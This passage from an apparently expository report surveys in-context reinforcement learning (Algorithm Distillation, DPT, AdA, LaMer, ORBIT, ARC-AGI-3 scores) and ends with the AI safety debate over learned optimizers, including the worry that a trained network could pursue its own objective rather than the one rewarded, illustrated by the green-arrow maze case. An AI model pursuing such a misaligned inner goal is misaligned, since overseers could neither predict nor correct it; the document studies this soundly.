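The history includes the rewards, but the formula does not favour actions that increase them. The transformer can still improve from trial to trial because it imitates agents that did. If its context holds three mediocre trials, the best prediction for the fourth is slightly better play, since that is what usually came next in the recordings. Acting on this prediction adds a better trial to the context, and the transformer then predicts still better play. The recorded agents also began with no knowledge of their tasks, so imitating them carries less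 risk of self-delusion than imitating experts.

Laskin and colleagues chose environments with short trials, in which the agent cannot see where the reward is:

| Environment | What the agent has to find | Start of each trial |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dark Room | A hidden square in a 9 × 9 grid | Centre |
| Dark Room (Hard) | A hidden square in a 17 × 17 grid, which gives a reward only once | Centre |
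| Dark Key-to-Door | An invisible key, then an invisible door, in a 9 × 9 grid | Random |
| Watermaze | A hidden platform in a 3D world, using camera images | Centre |

The transformer improved over repeated trials in all four environments. In the grids it matched RL² agents that had trained on reward for a billion steps, and in the Watermaze it came within 13% of them. The team also trained an identical transformer on recordings of agents that had finished learning. Its scores stayed flat or fell in three environments and rose slightly in Key-to-Door. Near-optimal learning required a context of two to four trials, long enough to show progress.

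Algorithm Distillation needed fewer steps in a new task than the algorithm it had imitated. That algorithm ran up to 100 copies of an agent in parallel and pooled their experience, but each recording followed only one copy. So the transformer learned to improve at the pace of a single copy that had benefited from all the others. Keeping only every tenth trial of a recording also sped up learning, because each remaining trial was a bigger improvement on the one before. The original algorithm still reached slightly higher scores in the end.

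### A simpler explanation

Some readers took these results as evidence that a transformer had learned a general reinforcement learning algorithm. Critics objected that a much simpler rule would be enough to produce them. The agent could return to where a reward occurred if the context contains one, and wander otherwise. Tasks in Dark Room differ only in the goal's location, so an agent that has found the goal once has nothing more to learn about the task.

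The expert-trained transformer's failure doesn't refute this objection. Experts find the reward in almost every trial, so their recordings rarely show what to do when no reward comes. A transformer trained on them may keep walking to one familiar location, while one trained on learners can imitate a beginner's wandering until it finds the goal.

The rule the critics describe still counts as in-context learning. In Dark Room it is also fairly close to the Bayes-optimal strategy, which searches systematically instead of wandering and then returns to the goal in the same way. An agent with this narrow rule would therefore behave much like one with a general algorithm in that environment.

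The Key-to-Door experiments are more informative than those in Dark Room and the Watermaze, where an agent always starts from the same place and could succeed by replaying the movements of a rewarded trial. In Key-to-Door the start varies, so the agent has to remember two locations and head for them in the right order. Transformers trained on up to 18 of the 6,561 possible Key-to-Door tasks did not improve on new ones, while the best had trained on 1,212 or 2,424. This makes it unlikely that the transformer had merely memorised a list of goals. But it would also need many examples to learn the critics' rule, so this result can't show which of the two explanations is right.

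The strongest evidence against the critics comes from a test on ten-armed bandits. The rewards were usually on odd-numbered arms in training and on even-numbered arms in the test. The recordings came from UCB, a standard bandit algorithm that favours arms that have given high rewards or that it has seldom tried. The transformer did nearly as well as UCB on the reversed bandits, while RL² did worse. Favouring odd arms had earned RL² more reward in training. UCB ignores such regularities, and the transformer trained to imitate it did too. So Algorithm Distillation can reproduce a response to evidence and not just a preference for certain actions, at least on bandits, where a good response is fairly simple.

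The critics did not dispute that the transformer's behaviour improved, but they questioned how general the improvement was. They proposed training a transformer on Dark Room and testing whether it could learn a task with keys and locked boxes. Laskin and colleagues had varied goals and rewards but never the type of task, so their results support the narrower claim that a model trained to predict a learner's actions can itself learn similar tasks.

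### Predicting the best action

Algorithm Distillation teaches a transformer to do slightly better than its context. Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, trained one to go straight to the best action instead. Each training example for their Decision-Pretrained Transformer, or DPT, has three parts: a set D of interactions with some task, a situation s in the same task, and the optimal action a* in that situation. The interactions can be poor or even random, because they serve only as evidence about the task. Training reduces

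L(W) = − Σⱼ log P_W( a* | s, Dⱼ )

where Dⱼ contains the first j interactions, so the transformer learns to answer with any amount of evidence.

In a new task, DPT starts with no interactions, samples an action from its predicted probabilities at each step, and adds the results to its context after each trial. Nobody trained it to explore. It explores because, with little evidence, it cannot tell which task it is in. Its ideal prediction is

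P(a | s, D) = Σ over tasks θ of p(θ | D) · P(a is optimal in s | θ)

Sampling from this formula is equivalent to drawing a plausible task and taking the best action for it. On bandits this is exactly the Thompson sampling described earlier, and the general version is called posterior sampling. It wastes reward when only one press remains, but it keeps testing the alternatives when many remain.

Lee and colleagues proved that the match is exact if the transformer fits its training distribution perfectly and the actions in its context depended only on what the recorded agent had observed, not on hidden knowledge of the task. In tasks with several steps, the transformer also needs its own earlier choices from the current trial as input. Without them, it effectively draws a new task at every step, so it might take one step towards a goal on the left and the next towards a goal on the right. The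 team's experiments used the simpler version, without this input.

The theorem also implies that a perfectly trained DPT would never choose the eleventh arm in the earlier bandit, even though it is informative, because that arm is never the best action.

On ordinary five-armed bandits, DPT did as well as UCB and Thompson sampling. In another set of bandits, the arms' payouts depended on a few hidden numbers, so pulling one arm gave information about the others. DPT's data came from a version of Thompson sampling that ignored this connection, yet DPT lost much less reward than that algorithm and nearly matched one that was given the structure. DPT can surpass the source of its data because the recorded interactions serve only as evidence, and the correct answers it is trained to predict come from the task itself.

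DPT also learned faster than Algorithm Distillation in a 10 × 10 Dark Room with goals it had not trained on. Given random interactions that had earned an average of 1.1, it earned an average of 61.5. To make the comparison fair, Lee and colleagues trained a version of DPT on recordings of ordinary learning agents, using the finished agents' choices as the correct answers. This version still did better than Algorithm Distillation, so the advantage comes from what the transformer has to predict rather than from better data. But the critics' point applies here too, because DPT walked directly to the goal when the interactions included a step onto it.

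### Where AdA belongs

In *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Chandra and Zhang (2025) distinguish two ways to train agents that learn in context. Supervised pretraining trains a network to predict recorded or recommended actions, while reinforcement pretraining uses an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm to train it to act well or estimate values. They find it unsurprising that a network trained to imitate a learning algorithm behaves like one, but more surprising that a network trained only on reward also does.

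| | Algorithm Distillation | DPT | AdA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training target | What a learning agent did next | The best action in the task | Reward |
| Training data | Recordings | Recordings with correct answers | AdA's own actions |
| Result of perfect training | The recorded way of learning | Posterior sampling | The highest expected discounted reward |

AdA is an example of reinforcement pretraining, even though it imitated a teacher for the first 4% of its training. That teacher had learned from reward alone, so no one gave either network a learning procedure to copy. AdA's inner learning is therefore harder to identify than Algorithm Distillation's, where researchers at least know which algorithm to compare the transformer with.

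### What theory has proved

For one narrow problem, mathematicians can now say which algorithm reinforcement pretraining favours. The problem is to estimate the value of each situation under a fixed policy, using a record of situations and rewards in the context. Temporal-difference learning solves it by repeatedly correcting each estimate v towards the reward r plus the discounted estimate v′ for the next situation:

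v ← v + α( r + γv′ − v )

Suppose place A always leads to place B, where the agent receives a reward of 1 and the trial ends. All estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9 and the step size α is 1. The first pass raises B's estimate to 1 but leaves A's at 0, because B's estimate was 0 when the pass began. The second pass raises A's estimate to 0.9.

Earlier work had found transformers in which each layer carries out one such pass. Wang, Chandra and Zhang proved that, with the right weights, the remaining error shrinks at least as fast as γ raised to the number of layers. With γ at 0.9 and 30 layers, the remaining error is at most about 4% of the largest value. They also proved that these weights reach the lowest possible training loss as the number of layers grows without limit.

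In the experiments, 30-layer networks learned approximately these weights from 20,000 random tasks. The same weights appeared when outer learning used complete returns instead of temporal differences, so the inner algorithm was not a copy of the outer one.

The proofs require linear attention and fix many weights at zero in advance. The context has to list every situation and the probabilities of what follows. Even if certain weights achieve the lowest possible loss, training may not reach them, and other weights may do equally well.

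Two papers from 2026 relax some of these conditions. In *Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought*, Xie, Chandra and colleagues (2026) replace the many layers with a single layer that writes intermediate results into its own context, one for each pass over the recorded experience. The context can then be a single record of experience, with no probabilities supplied. More passes reduce the error down to a floor that depends on the record's length. The predicted pattern still emerged in their experiments, where every weight was free to change.

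*One for All* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to ordinary attention by using its exponential comparisons, but still doesn't normalize them to sum to one. The paper constructs weights by hand that perform a version of temporal-difference learning in which evidence about one situation also counts toward similar ones. One set of weights could estimate values in several simulated robot tasks, but with a constant error added to every estimate. The paper's theorem doesn't show that training would find such weights.

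All three papers study how to estimate values but not how to choose actions, so they don't explain how an agent learns to explore. They also don't show which algorithm AdA uses. AdA has only six layers and a discount factor of 0.99, so with one pass of the calculation per layer, the error remaining at each step could be as large as 94% of the largest value. If AdA uses anything like this method, it would have to spread the calculation over many steps or take shortcuts that the theory doesn't cover.

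### What outsiders could reproduce

Outside researchers could not easily repeat DeepMind's experiments, because XLand is not public and few academic groups could afford to train at AdA's scale. Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023) therefore built *XLand-MiniGrid*, an open version that keeps XLand's production rules but takes place on a flat grid. In one task, placing a blue pyramid next to a purple square turns both into a red circle, which the agent must then put next to a green circle. If the agent instead puts the purple square next to a yellow circle, the trial becomes unsolvable.

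The generator builds trees of up to 18 rules, and the published collections contain up to three million sets of rules. In the main experiments, the agent sees neither the rules nor the goal, so, unlike AdA, it must also find out what earns reward. On several graphics processors, an agent can train on almost six million steps per second, compared with AdA's 40,000.

That speed did not produce an agent comparable to AdA. Nikulin and colleagues trained RL² agents with a plain GRU and measured their total reward over 25 trials. On the most varied collection of tasks, the agents remained far from optimal even after a trillion steps, ten times AdA's total. The team also tested agents on entire types of goal withheld from training. This was a stricter test than AdA's, which used new combinations of familiar parts, and performance dropped sharply even on the simplest tasks.

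These results are consistent with DeepMind's, since the plain GRU also failed in XLand 2.0, and the open agents had no attention, automatic curriculum or teacher. They suggest that a huge amount of experience cannot make up for a weak training method.

Researchers also used the grid world to test learning from recordings on harder tasks than Dark Room. For *XLand-100B* (2024), Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues used 50,000 GPU hours to record complete learning histories on nearly 30,000 tasks, totalling 100 billion steps. Common methods of in-context reinforcement learning, trained on these data, generalised poorly to new and varied tasks. This supports the critics of Algorithm Distillation, because success in environments where one reward reveals the whole task did not carry over to tasks with chains of hidden rules.

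By 2026, open research had turned to collecting recordings from many environments. In *Towards Scalable Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Large Decision Models*, Kulak (2026) trained a single transformer with 308 million weights on about 3,000 environments, including video games, robot control and inventory management. Like DPT, it was trained to predict the choices of agents that had finished learning. The transformer matched these specialist agents in about 1,000 environments. But the tests mainly used environments from its training data, which it could identify and then handle using a policy stored in its weights. Kulak leaves open whether it can adapt to unfamiliar environments.

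*Vintix II* (2026) tests adaptation more directly. It extends DPT to tasks with continuous actions, such as the forces a robot applies, and reports substantially better performance on unseen tasks than earlier models of its kind. Its open dataset has over 700 million steps from 209 training tasks in ten domains, with another 46 tasks held out for testing. The domains are more varied than anything in XLand, but AdA's larger pool contained half a million games, and in Laskin and colleagues' experiments a transformer learned to learn only when it was trained on enough tasks.

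## 2024 to 2026: language models that learn by trial and error

Training a model only to predict text gives it little incentive to explore, and tests in 2024 suggested that language models explored badly. *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on a bandit with five buttons. One button gave a reward 60% of the time, and each of the others did so 40% of the time. In each round, the prompt described the problem and gave the results so far, and the model chose the next button. Runs usually lasted 100 rounds.

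GPT-4 did best of the three, but under most prompts it settled on a button too early. These are the shares of runs in which a player never pressed the best button in the last 50 rounds:

| Player | Runs that abandoned the best button |
| --- | --- |
| Thompson sampling | 1% |
| UCB | 2% |
| Always pressing the button with the best average so far | 48% |
| GPT-4, simplest prompt | 50% |
| GPT-4, most helpful prompt | 0% |

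Each GPT-4 figure comes from only ten runs, but in a longer test of 500 rounds, the simplest prompt failed more than 60% of the time. With some other prompts, GPT-4 instead kept pressing all five buttons about equally often to the end.

The prompt that worked included a hint to explore, each button's average in place of the list of results, and a request for written reasoning before each choice. With this prompt, GPT-4 abandoned the best button 3% of the time in 40 runs of 200 rounds. With the plain list instead of the averages, it did so 12% of the time.

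GPT-4 may therefore have had trouble reading its own record as well as trouble exploring. *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (Harris and Slivkins, 2025) tested the reading separately by giving models a finished record and asking which button had the best average. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often got it wrong, while GPT-5-mini was always right. On harder problems, where the best button depended on numbers shown on a screen, even GPT-5 models did worse than a simple linear regression. These tests show that the 2024 results describe older models and that some of the apparent failure to explore was a failure to work out averages, but they don't show whether the newer models would have collected a good record themselves.

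### Rewarding a language model for later trials

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, applied AdA's recipe to a pretrained model. Their method, LaMer, starts from Qwen3-4B, an open language model with 4 billion weights. (The paper swaps "trial" and "episode"; the terms here follow AdA's usage.)

An episode has up to three trials at the same puzzle, each from the same starting position. After a failed trial, the model writes a reflection on what went wrong and a plan for the next attempt. The prompt for the next trial contains this reflection and the record of the failed attempt. A success earns a reward of 10 and ends the episode.

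Training adds up the returns g of the three trials, with a discount of 0.6 per trial:

G = g₀ + 0.6 g₁ + 0.36 g₂

Leaving aside a further discount within trials, a success is worth 10 in the first trial, 6 in the second and 3.6 in the third. Suppose the agent could use the first trial purely to investigate and then be sure of succeeding in the second. That would be worth 6. If it instead made direct attempts that each succeeded half the time and taught it nothing, it could expect

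10 × (0.5 + 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.36 × 0.125) ≈ 7

At a success rate of 30% per attempt, the direct approach would be worth 4.8. Investigating first is therefore worth more under this objective when direct attempts succeed less than about 40% of the time.

AdA's discount applied to every step, so it weakened later rewards more when trials were long. LaMer gives the next trial a weight of 0.6 regardless of trial length. It also uses the next trial's reward to train the model's reflections, so the model learns to write useful ones. AdA's training has no equivalent. But AdA's episodes continued after a success, which rewarded it for solving the task faster the next time. LaMer's episodes end after a success, so it gets no practice at refining a solution.

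The main tests used Sokoban (pushing boxes onto targets), MineSweeper, and Webshop, a simulated online shop in which the agent has to find a product that fits a description. The strongest baseline was the same model trained on single trials with the same reinforcement learning algorithm and the same total number of trials. The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved within one trial and within three:

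| Agent | Sokoban | MineSweeper | Webshop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 6.8 → 12.9 | 4.5 → 8.6 | 1.4 → 2.3 |
| Untrained, but prompted to write reflections | 6.4 → 12.1 | 5.5 → 9.8 | 2.7 → 3.5 |
| Trained on single trials | 41.6 → 44.1 | 52.0 → 55.1 | 73.4 → 75.2 |
| LaMer | 42.4 → 55.9 | 44.1 → 74.4 | 67.8 → 89.1 |

Retrying hardly helped the agent trained on single trials. It solved 41.6% of Sokoban puzzles on the first attempt and 44.1% within three, so it mostly failed the same puzzles again. If the attempts had been independent, three would have solved about 80%. Jiang and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning had made the agent's attempts more alike, while LaMer kept more of the original model's variety.

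On MineSweeper and Webshop, LaMer did worse than the baseline in the first trial and much better by the third. An agent that gives up early reward for information should produce this pattern, which AdA's scores showed no sign of. But LaMer may have started worse because, with the same total number of trials, it had practised first attempts only a third as often as the baseline. When the team repeated the experiment with a different language model, Llama 3.1 8B, LaMer was ahead from the first trial.

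Sokoban has no hidden information, so a good enough planner could solve every puzzle on the first try. LaMer's 12-point lead there must come from learning to avoid a planning mistake it has already made, rather than from exploration.

LaMer also outperformed the baseline on tasks that differed from its training. It did so at every level of difficulty when the puzzles had more boxes or more mines. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, the agents trained on four kinds of chore and were tested on two others. LaMer succeeded at 81% of the chores that involved cooling an object, compared with 58% for the baseline, and at 50% of those that involved two objects, compared with 36%. The new chores still took place in a familiar simulated house, so they differed from the training tasks about as much as AdA's hand-written probe tasks differed from its own.

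### Games left out of the training

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, set a harder test by training Qwen3 models on five games and testing them on two others. The training games were rock-paper-scissors against a biased opponent, Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle and a simplified Blackjack, with 512 versions of each. The test games were Maze, in which the agent sees only the four neighbouring squares, and Mastermind.

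The ORBIT method always uses three trials and keeps the whole transcript in the context. It does not ask for reflections, although the model can reason in writing before it acts. The reward is the number of successful trials, with no discount. For each task, the program runs four episodes and compares their rewards. If the rewards are 0, 1, 1 and 2, the average is 1, so training makes every choice in the episode that scored 2 more likely and every choice in the episode that scored 0 less likely. A move that failed in the first trial but revealed something useful can therefore be reinforced. A pointless move in a good episode can be reinforced too, and this error only averages out over many episodes. AdA's value estimates allow finer distinctions between moves.

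| | AdA | LaMer | ORBIT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | Random weights | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B in most experiments |
| Trials per episode | 1 to 6 | Up to 3, ending at the first success | 3 |
| Weight of a reward one trial later | 0.05 to 0.47 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Kept between trials | Activations | Transcripts and reflections | Transcripts |
| Main test | New combinations of familiar parts | New puzzles of the same kind | Two games left out of the training |

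In the third trial, the 8-billion-weight models succeeded this often:

| Agent | Maze | Mastermind |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained | 22% | 27% |
| Trained on single trials of the same five games | 45% | 21% |
| ORBIT | 55% | 59% |

A version with 14 billion weights matched GPT-5.2, a much stronger model to begin with, on the average of the two games. ORBIT needed five games to learn to learn, compared with half a million for AdA. Pretraining accounts for most of that difference. The reinforcement learning didn't include the two test games, but Qwen3's pretraining text almost certainly covered mazes and Mastermind. Qwen3 could also follow written rules from the start, while AdA had to learn even how to walk to a cube.

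The agent trained on single trials had also practised Wordle, which resembles Mastermind in that both involve guessing a hidden sequence from feedback on each guess. It still did slightly worse at Mastermind than the untrained model. It lacked the ability to use earlier trials. The hidden code has three different digits from 1 to 6, which makes 120 possibilities, and the agent gets three guesses per trial. Three guesses are often too few, but nine guesses over three trials are more than enough for an ideal player. ORBIT's 59% is therefore a large improvement but still far from optimal.

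### Isolating the effect of cross-trial reward

LaMer's main comparison tests several changes at once, because the baseline could not remember its earlier attempts. When Jiang and colleagues gave the baseline the same transcripts and reflections as LaMer, it solved 47.9% of the Sokoban puzzles within three trials, 60.4% of the MineSweeper puzzles and 74.0% of the Webshop tasks. LaMer's lead shrank to 8 points on Sokoban and 14 on MineSweeper, and grew slightly to 15 on Webshop. Access to the transcripts and reflections therefore explains at most about a third of LaMer's original lead.

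ORBIT's comparison with single-trial training comes closest to separating AdA's recipe from ordinary reinforcement learning on new games, since both agents trained on the same five games and had access to the transcript in the test. But ORBIT was both rewarded for later successes and trained to act with a long transcript in its context. The other agent had trained only on isolated trials, so a record of its own failures may simply have disrupted its play. This would explain why its scores levelled off or fell from one trial to the next.

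An experiment that isolates the effect of the reward would train both agents on three-trial episodes with full memory, but give only one credit for setting up later successes. LaMer's discount experiment has this form, because it changes only the weight of later trials. Weights around 0.6 worked best in Sokoban and Webshop, and 0.9 worked best in MineSweeper, so the amount of cross-trial credit matters, but more is not always better. MineSweeper probably benefits from the most because a mine found in one trial is in the same place in the next.

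Lin and colleagues also measured exploration directly, by counting the new squares an agent visited in a maze after failing the first trial. The untrained model visited 1.6 new squares on average, the agent trained on single trials 4.1, and ORBIT 4.7, so ordinary reinforcement learning produced most of the increase. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because a better agent fails only in the harder mazes. Together with the Mastermind scores, this suggests that training across trials mainly taught the model to use what it had found, and did less to increase exploration.

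### ARC-AGI-3

The largest models have since been tested on a much less familiar set of games. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, consists of abstract turn-based games on a coloured grid. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal, whereas AdA was always told its goal. Each game has several levels, so a player can apply what it learned in earlier levels to later ones.

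People can solve all the games. At launch, the best of the leading models scored 0.50%, according to Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*. Nine months later, the benchmark was close to solved:

| Model | Standard setup | Setup adapted to the provider's models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (March) | 0.5% | |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
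| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (by December) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (by December) | 81.2% | |

TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported the first perfect score by any model on 18 November. The December figures are from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

The two setups differ in what the model retains. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, a model in the standard setup carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also preserves the model's reasoning from earlier moves, which outsiders can't read, and condenses long conversations to fit in the context. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported that these two features tripled the scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no leading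 model had got past the first level in the standard setup, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with the features switched on.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the number of actions the model took with a human baseline, because a model could score highly by trying everything rather than by learning quickly. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it, in tests with about 500 members of the public. In the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than this on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected models to keep needing more actions than people even after they could win. AdA had similarly matched human players, but GPT-6 Astra had not trained on these games and had to work out their goals.

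### Whether AdA-style training is needed

AdA started from scratch, but these scores show that a system can learn unfamiliar interactive games efficiently without doing so. They don't show whether reward across trials is needed, because several things changed at once. Leading models combine pretraining, extensive reinforcement learning, written reasoning and a test setup that manages their memory. Nobody outside the companies can remove one of these and measure how well the system performs without it. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the model impressive but complained that little was known about how it works. Its training is part of what is unknown.

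Ordinary reinforcement learning may also already include something like AdA's training method. For example, a model might be trained to fix software and allowed to run the tests as often as it likes before submitting its answer. Because the reward depends only on the final version, the model can use early runs to find out what is wrong with little penalty. This counts as one trial, but it rewards investigating first and using the results later, much as an AdA episode does. If leading models have trained on many tasks of this kind, they may have learned to explore without anyone intending to teach them.

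*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (2026) describes the agent that Frieder built and entered in the 2026 ARC Prize competition. The agent uses Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open language model, compressed to run on a single graphics card. It tests its guesses about a game's rules with short bursts of actions. It records confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in files, which it can still read after its context has filled up. It scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard with no learned exploration policy and no training on the test games.

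Here the surrounding program supplies a method of experimenting that AdA had to learn from reward. This is fair evidence that a capable model can explore these games well without a separate stage of AdA-style training. It doesn't show that reinforcement learning is unnecessary, since one of the selected ARC-AGI-3 submissions switched to weights trained with it after six hours. Frieder credits the result to many complementary choices rather than any single component. Adding components doesn't always help, either. ARC Prize described another entry that could generate several candidate actions and choose between them, but its best run had all of this turned off.

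ARC-AGI-3 also avoids the random rewards that defeated GPT-4 in 2024. Its games are deterministic, so an action that does nothing once will do nothing the next time in the same situation. In a bandit problem, a button that gives a reward 60% of the time will fairly often look worse after a few presses than one that gives a reward 40% of the time, so a player has to keep retrying buttons that have done badly. Even in 2024, GPT-4 avoided abandoning buttons too early with most prompts when the bandit was easier, with a wide gap between the buttons' reward rates. A perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 therefore shows that a model can discover hidden rules, but not how well it explores when the evidence is noisy.

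### Notes and activations

AdA's memory fades unless the network relays information from older activations to newer ones. A language model also learns through activations, since it attends to its context, but it can write down a conclusion and reread it later. GPT-6 Astra's notes on one game included the line "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which recorded the player's position, what the player was carrying and which way the player faced. When ARC Prize let the model run code, it wrote four programs for a maze with guards, to plan routes, handle fights, predict patrols and compare its predictions with what happened.

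A written list of rejected guesses would have helped AdA in the yellow cube task, where it kept searching the left path after finding nothing there. In ORBIT's published maze example, a model avoids this mistake. In the third trial, it writes down its routes from the first two, notes that both failed, and turns right where it had previously gone up. Lin and colleagues chose the example, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

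In the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra lost anything it had not written in its notes, and the 37-point gap between the two setups measures the effect of that loss. Preserved reasoning probably explains only part of the benefit, because the model still rose from 35.2% to 96.7% with its reasoning effort set to "none". If it really wrote little or no hidden reasoning at that setting, most of the benefit must have come from keeping more of the record of the game itself.

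LaMer's results point the other way. Jiang and colleagues trained versions that kept only the transcripts, only the reflections, or both:

| Kept between trials | Sokoban | MineSweeper | Webshop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transcripts | 34.8% | 69.5% | 89.3% |
| Reflections | 56.4% | 80.5% | 92.8% |
| Both | 55.9% | 74.4% | 89.1% |

They suspect that short reflections give the model clearer guidance. The difference between the models may also matter. A model with 4 billion weights can easily miss relevant details in a long transcript, so a summary helps it. A much stronger model can find what it needs in the full record and does worse without it. Small models also have to learn to write useful notes. Prompting the untrained Qwen3-4B to reflect made almost no difference to its scores.

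Learning in activations suits tasks like AdA's better than learning by writing. Writing takes time, which doesn't matter in a turn-based game that counts only actions, but AdA had to act several times per second. Some of what it learned, such as how to carry out a solution faster, would also be hard to put into words.

Researchers can read notes, but the notes may not be accurate. One of LaMer's published MineSweeper reflections recommends a cell because it has no revealed neighbours, but also describes a neighbour showing a 2, and only revealed cells show numbers. Training rewards reflections that are followed by success, whether or not their reasoning is sound. Changing a note is a better test of whether a model depends on it. A researcher could swap two objects in a recorded rule and see whether the agent then brings the wrong pair together. To run the same experiment on AdA, researchers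 would first have to find where its activations store the rule.

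## 2019 to 2026: the dispute over whether such agents are learned optimizers

A training program optimizes AdA's weights. Before AdA existed, AI safety researchers were arguing about whether a network trained this way is itself an optimizer. They worry that a network with its own objective might competently pursue something other than what its training rewarded.

### The definition

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. Under this definition, a training program is an optimizer because it searches through possible weights, and so is a chess program that compares sequences of moves. If training produces a network that is itself an optimizer, the paper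 calls the network a mesa-optimizer (using "mesa" as the opposite of "meta") and its objective the mesa-objective.

Under this definition, whether a system is an optimizer depends on how it works, not on what it achieves. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because it does so only by somebody's design and doesn't compare ways of holding water.

Hubinger and colleagues expected mesa-optimizers mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019, but they gave a reason why varied tasks should favour them. In their toy model, training can spend a fixed amount of optimization, P. Building an inner optimizer of strength x costs f(x), and the training program has to spread the rest over N situations that each need a different policy. Each situation then receives

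( P − f(x) ) / N + x

Suppose that P is 1,000 and f(x) is x² (both invented). The best choices are:

| Situations N | Best x | Help from outer learning, per situation | Help from the inner optimizer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 5 | 97.5 | 5 |
| 40 | 20 | 15 | 20 |

As the number of situations, N, grows, outer learning can do less for each one, so an optimizer that works on whatever situation comes up becomes more valuable. AdA's half a million games look like a case of large N, although in the model each situation needs a completely different policy, which isn't true of AdA's games. AdA also has a memory, which Hubinger and colleagues expect to help because a search can store intermediate results there and continue at the next step.

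Other considerations in the same paper count against search in AdA. The paper predicts networks of finely tuned heuristics where training uses vastly more computation than acting. AdA's training used roughly 60 million times as many operations as its longest training episode. Training also improves a network in small steps, and a partial search algorithm may earn no more reward than having no search algorithm.

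Hubinger and colleagues did not look inside RL² or DeepMind's similar network, and they are careful to attribute claims about the two to the groups that built them. They call this research "the closest to producing mesa-optimizers of any existing machine learning research". In a footnote they go further and cite RL² as a demonstration that recurrent networks can learn optimization algorithms.

### Three claims about AdA

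People who call AdA a learned optimizer may mean any of three things:

1. It implements a learning algorithm. Its activations change with experience in a way that improves its later behaviour.
2. It searches or plans. Before acting, it compares possible actions or sequences of actions internally.
3. It has an objective of its own, something in the network that ranks outcomes and would go on steering AdA even where it led away from reward.

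The evidence for the first claim is good, since AdA improves over several trials with frozen weights. But the first claim doesn't imply the others. The two-button agent at the start of this report learns which button is better by adding and subtracting 1, without searching through alternatives. Conversely, a route planner with a fixed map searches without learning.

The second and third claims are harder to separate, because a search needs some way to score its options. Both must be true of a mesa-optimizer in the 2019 sense.

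### The 2020 exchange

In 2020, Adam Scholl drew attention to a 2018 model of the prefrontal cortex by Wang and colleagues. Matt Botvinick, who directed neuroscience research at DeepMind, had said in an interview that the team did not set out to build a network that learns in its activations. This learning appeared when they used reinforcement learning to train a network with memory on a series of related tasks. Scholl called this a relatively clear example of mesa-optimization and took it as tentative evidence that training strongly tends to produce it.

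Scholl pointed out that the network kept improving after its weights were fixed. In a bandit problem that alternated between stable and volatile periods, it also learned faster in the volatile ones, as people do, and its learning rate ended up far from the training program's.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that basic theory predicts all of this. The best policy for a bandit must depend on past rewards, and reinforcement learning often finds near-optimal policies. He argued that we should therefore expect a policy that responds to its history, and that seeing one shouldn't change anyone's estimate of how likely mesa-optimization is. Shah did not object to the phrase "learning algorithm", but he thought "conditioning on observations" described the same network equally well.

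Scholl was not persuaded, because the original researchers had been surprised despite knowing machine learning, and some of their experiments suggested look-ahead planning. Scholl also found it hard to see how RL² could navigate a maze without something like search.

Shah's answer depends on what "search" means. If it means a particular internal procedure, good behaviour can't show that a network uses it, because the network may have stored good responses instead. If it is broad enough to cover all fast learning, any generally capable system is a mesa-optimizer by definition, and no experiment could make that more or less likely. This seems right, and it applies equally to AdA's scores.

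Evan Hubinger, the 2019 paper's first author, agreed that the results were neither new nor evidence about the internal structure of models. Scholl wondered how this fitted with calling the same research the closest to producing mesa-optimizers. The two statements are compatible if "closest" refers to the training conditions, because RL² had varied tasks and a memory regardless of what its network computed.

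In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Hubinger explained why the definition depends on internal structure. Suppose an agent trains in small mazes that always have a green arrow at the exit. It may learn to reach the exit or to reach the arrow, and in training it behaves the same way in both cases. In a larger maze with the arrow in the middle, the two goals would lead it to different places. The host, Daniel Filan, objected that training selects mostly on behaviour, so a behavioural definition should be easier to reason about. Hubinger replied that when two networks behave identically in training, which one results depends on the internal structure the training process favours.

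A third position emerged in the same exchange. One participant suggested that the network might follow a trivial rule, such as usually choosing whichever picture had yielded the best reward in the last ten steps. Another replied that such networks do more than this and perform amortised Bayesian inference, which means that the work of finding the correct response to evidence is done during training, and the finished network applies the result with little computation.

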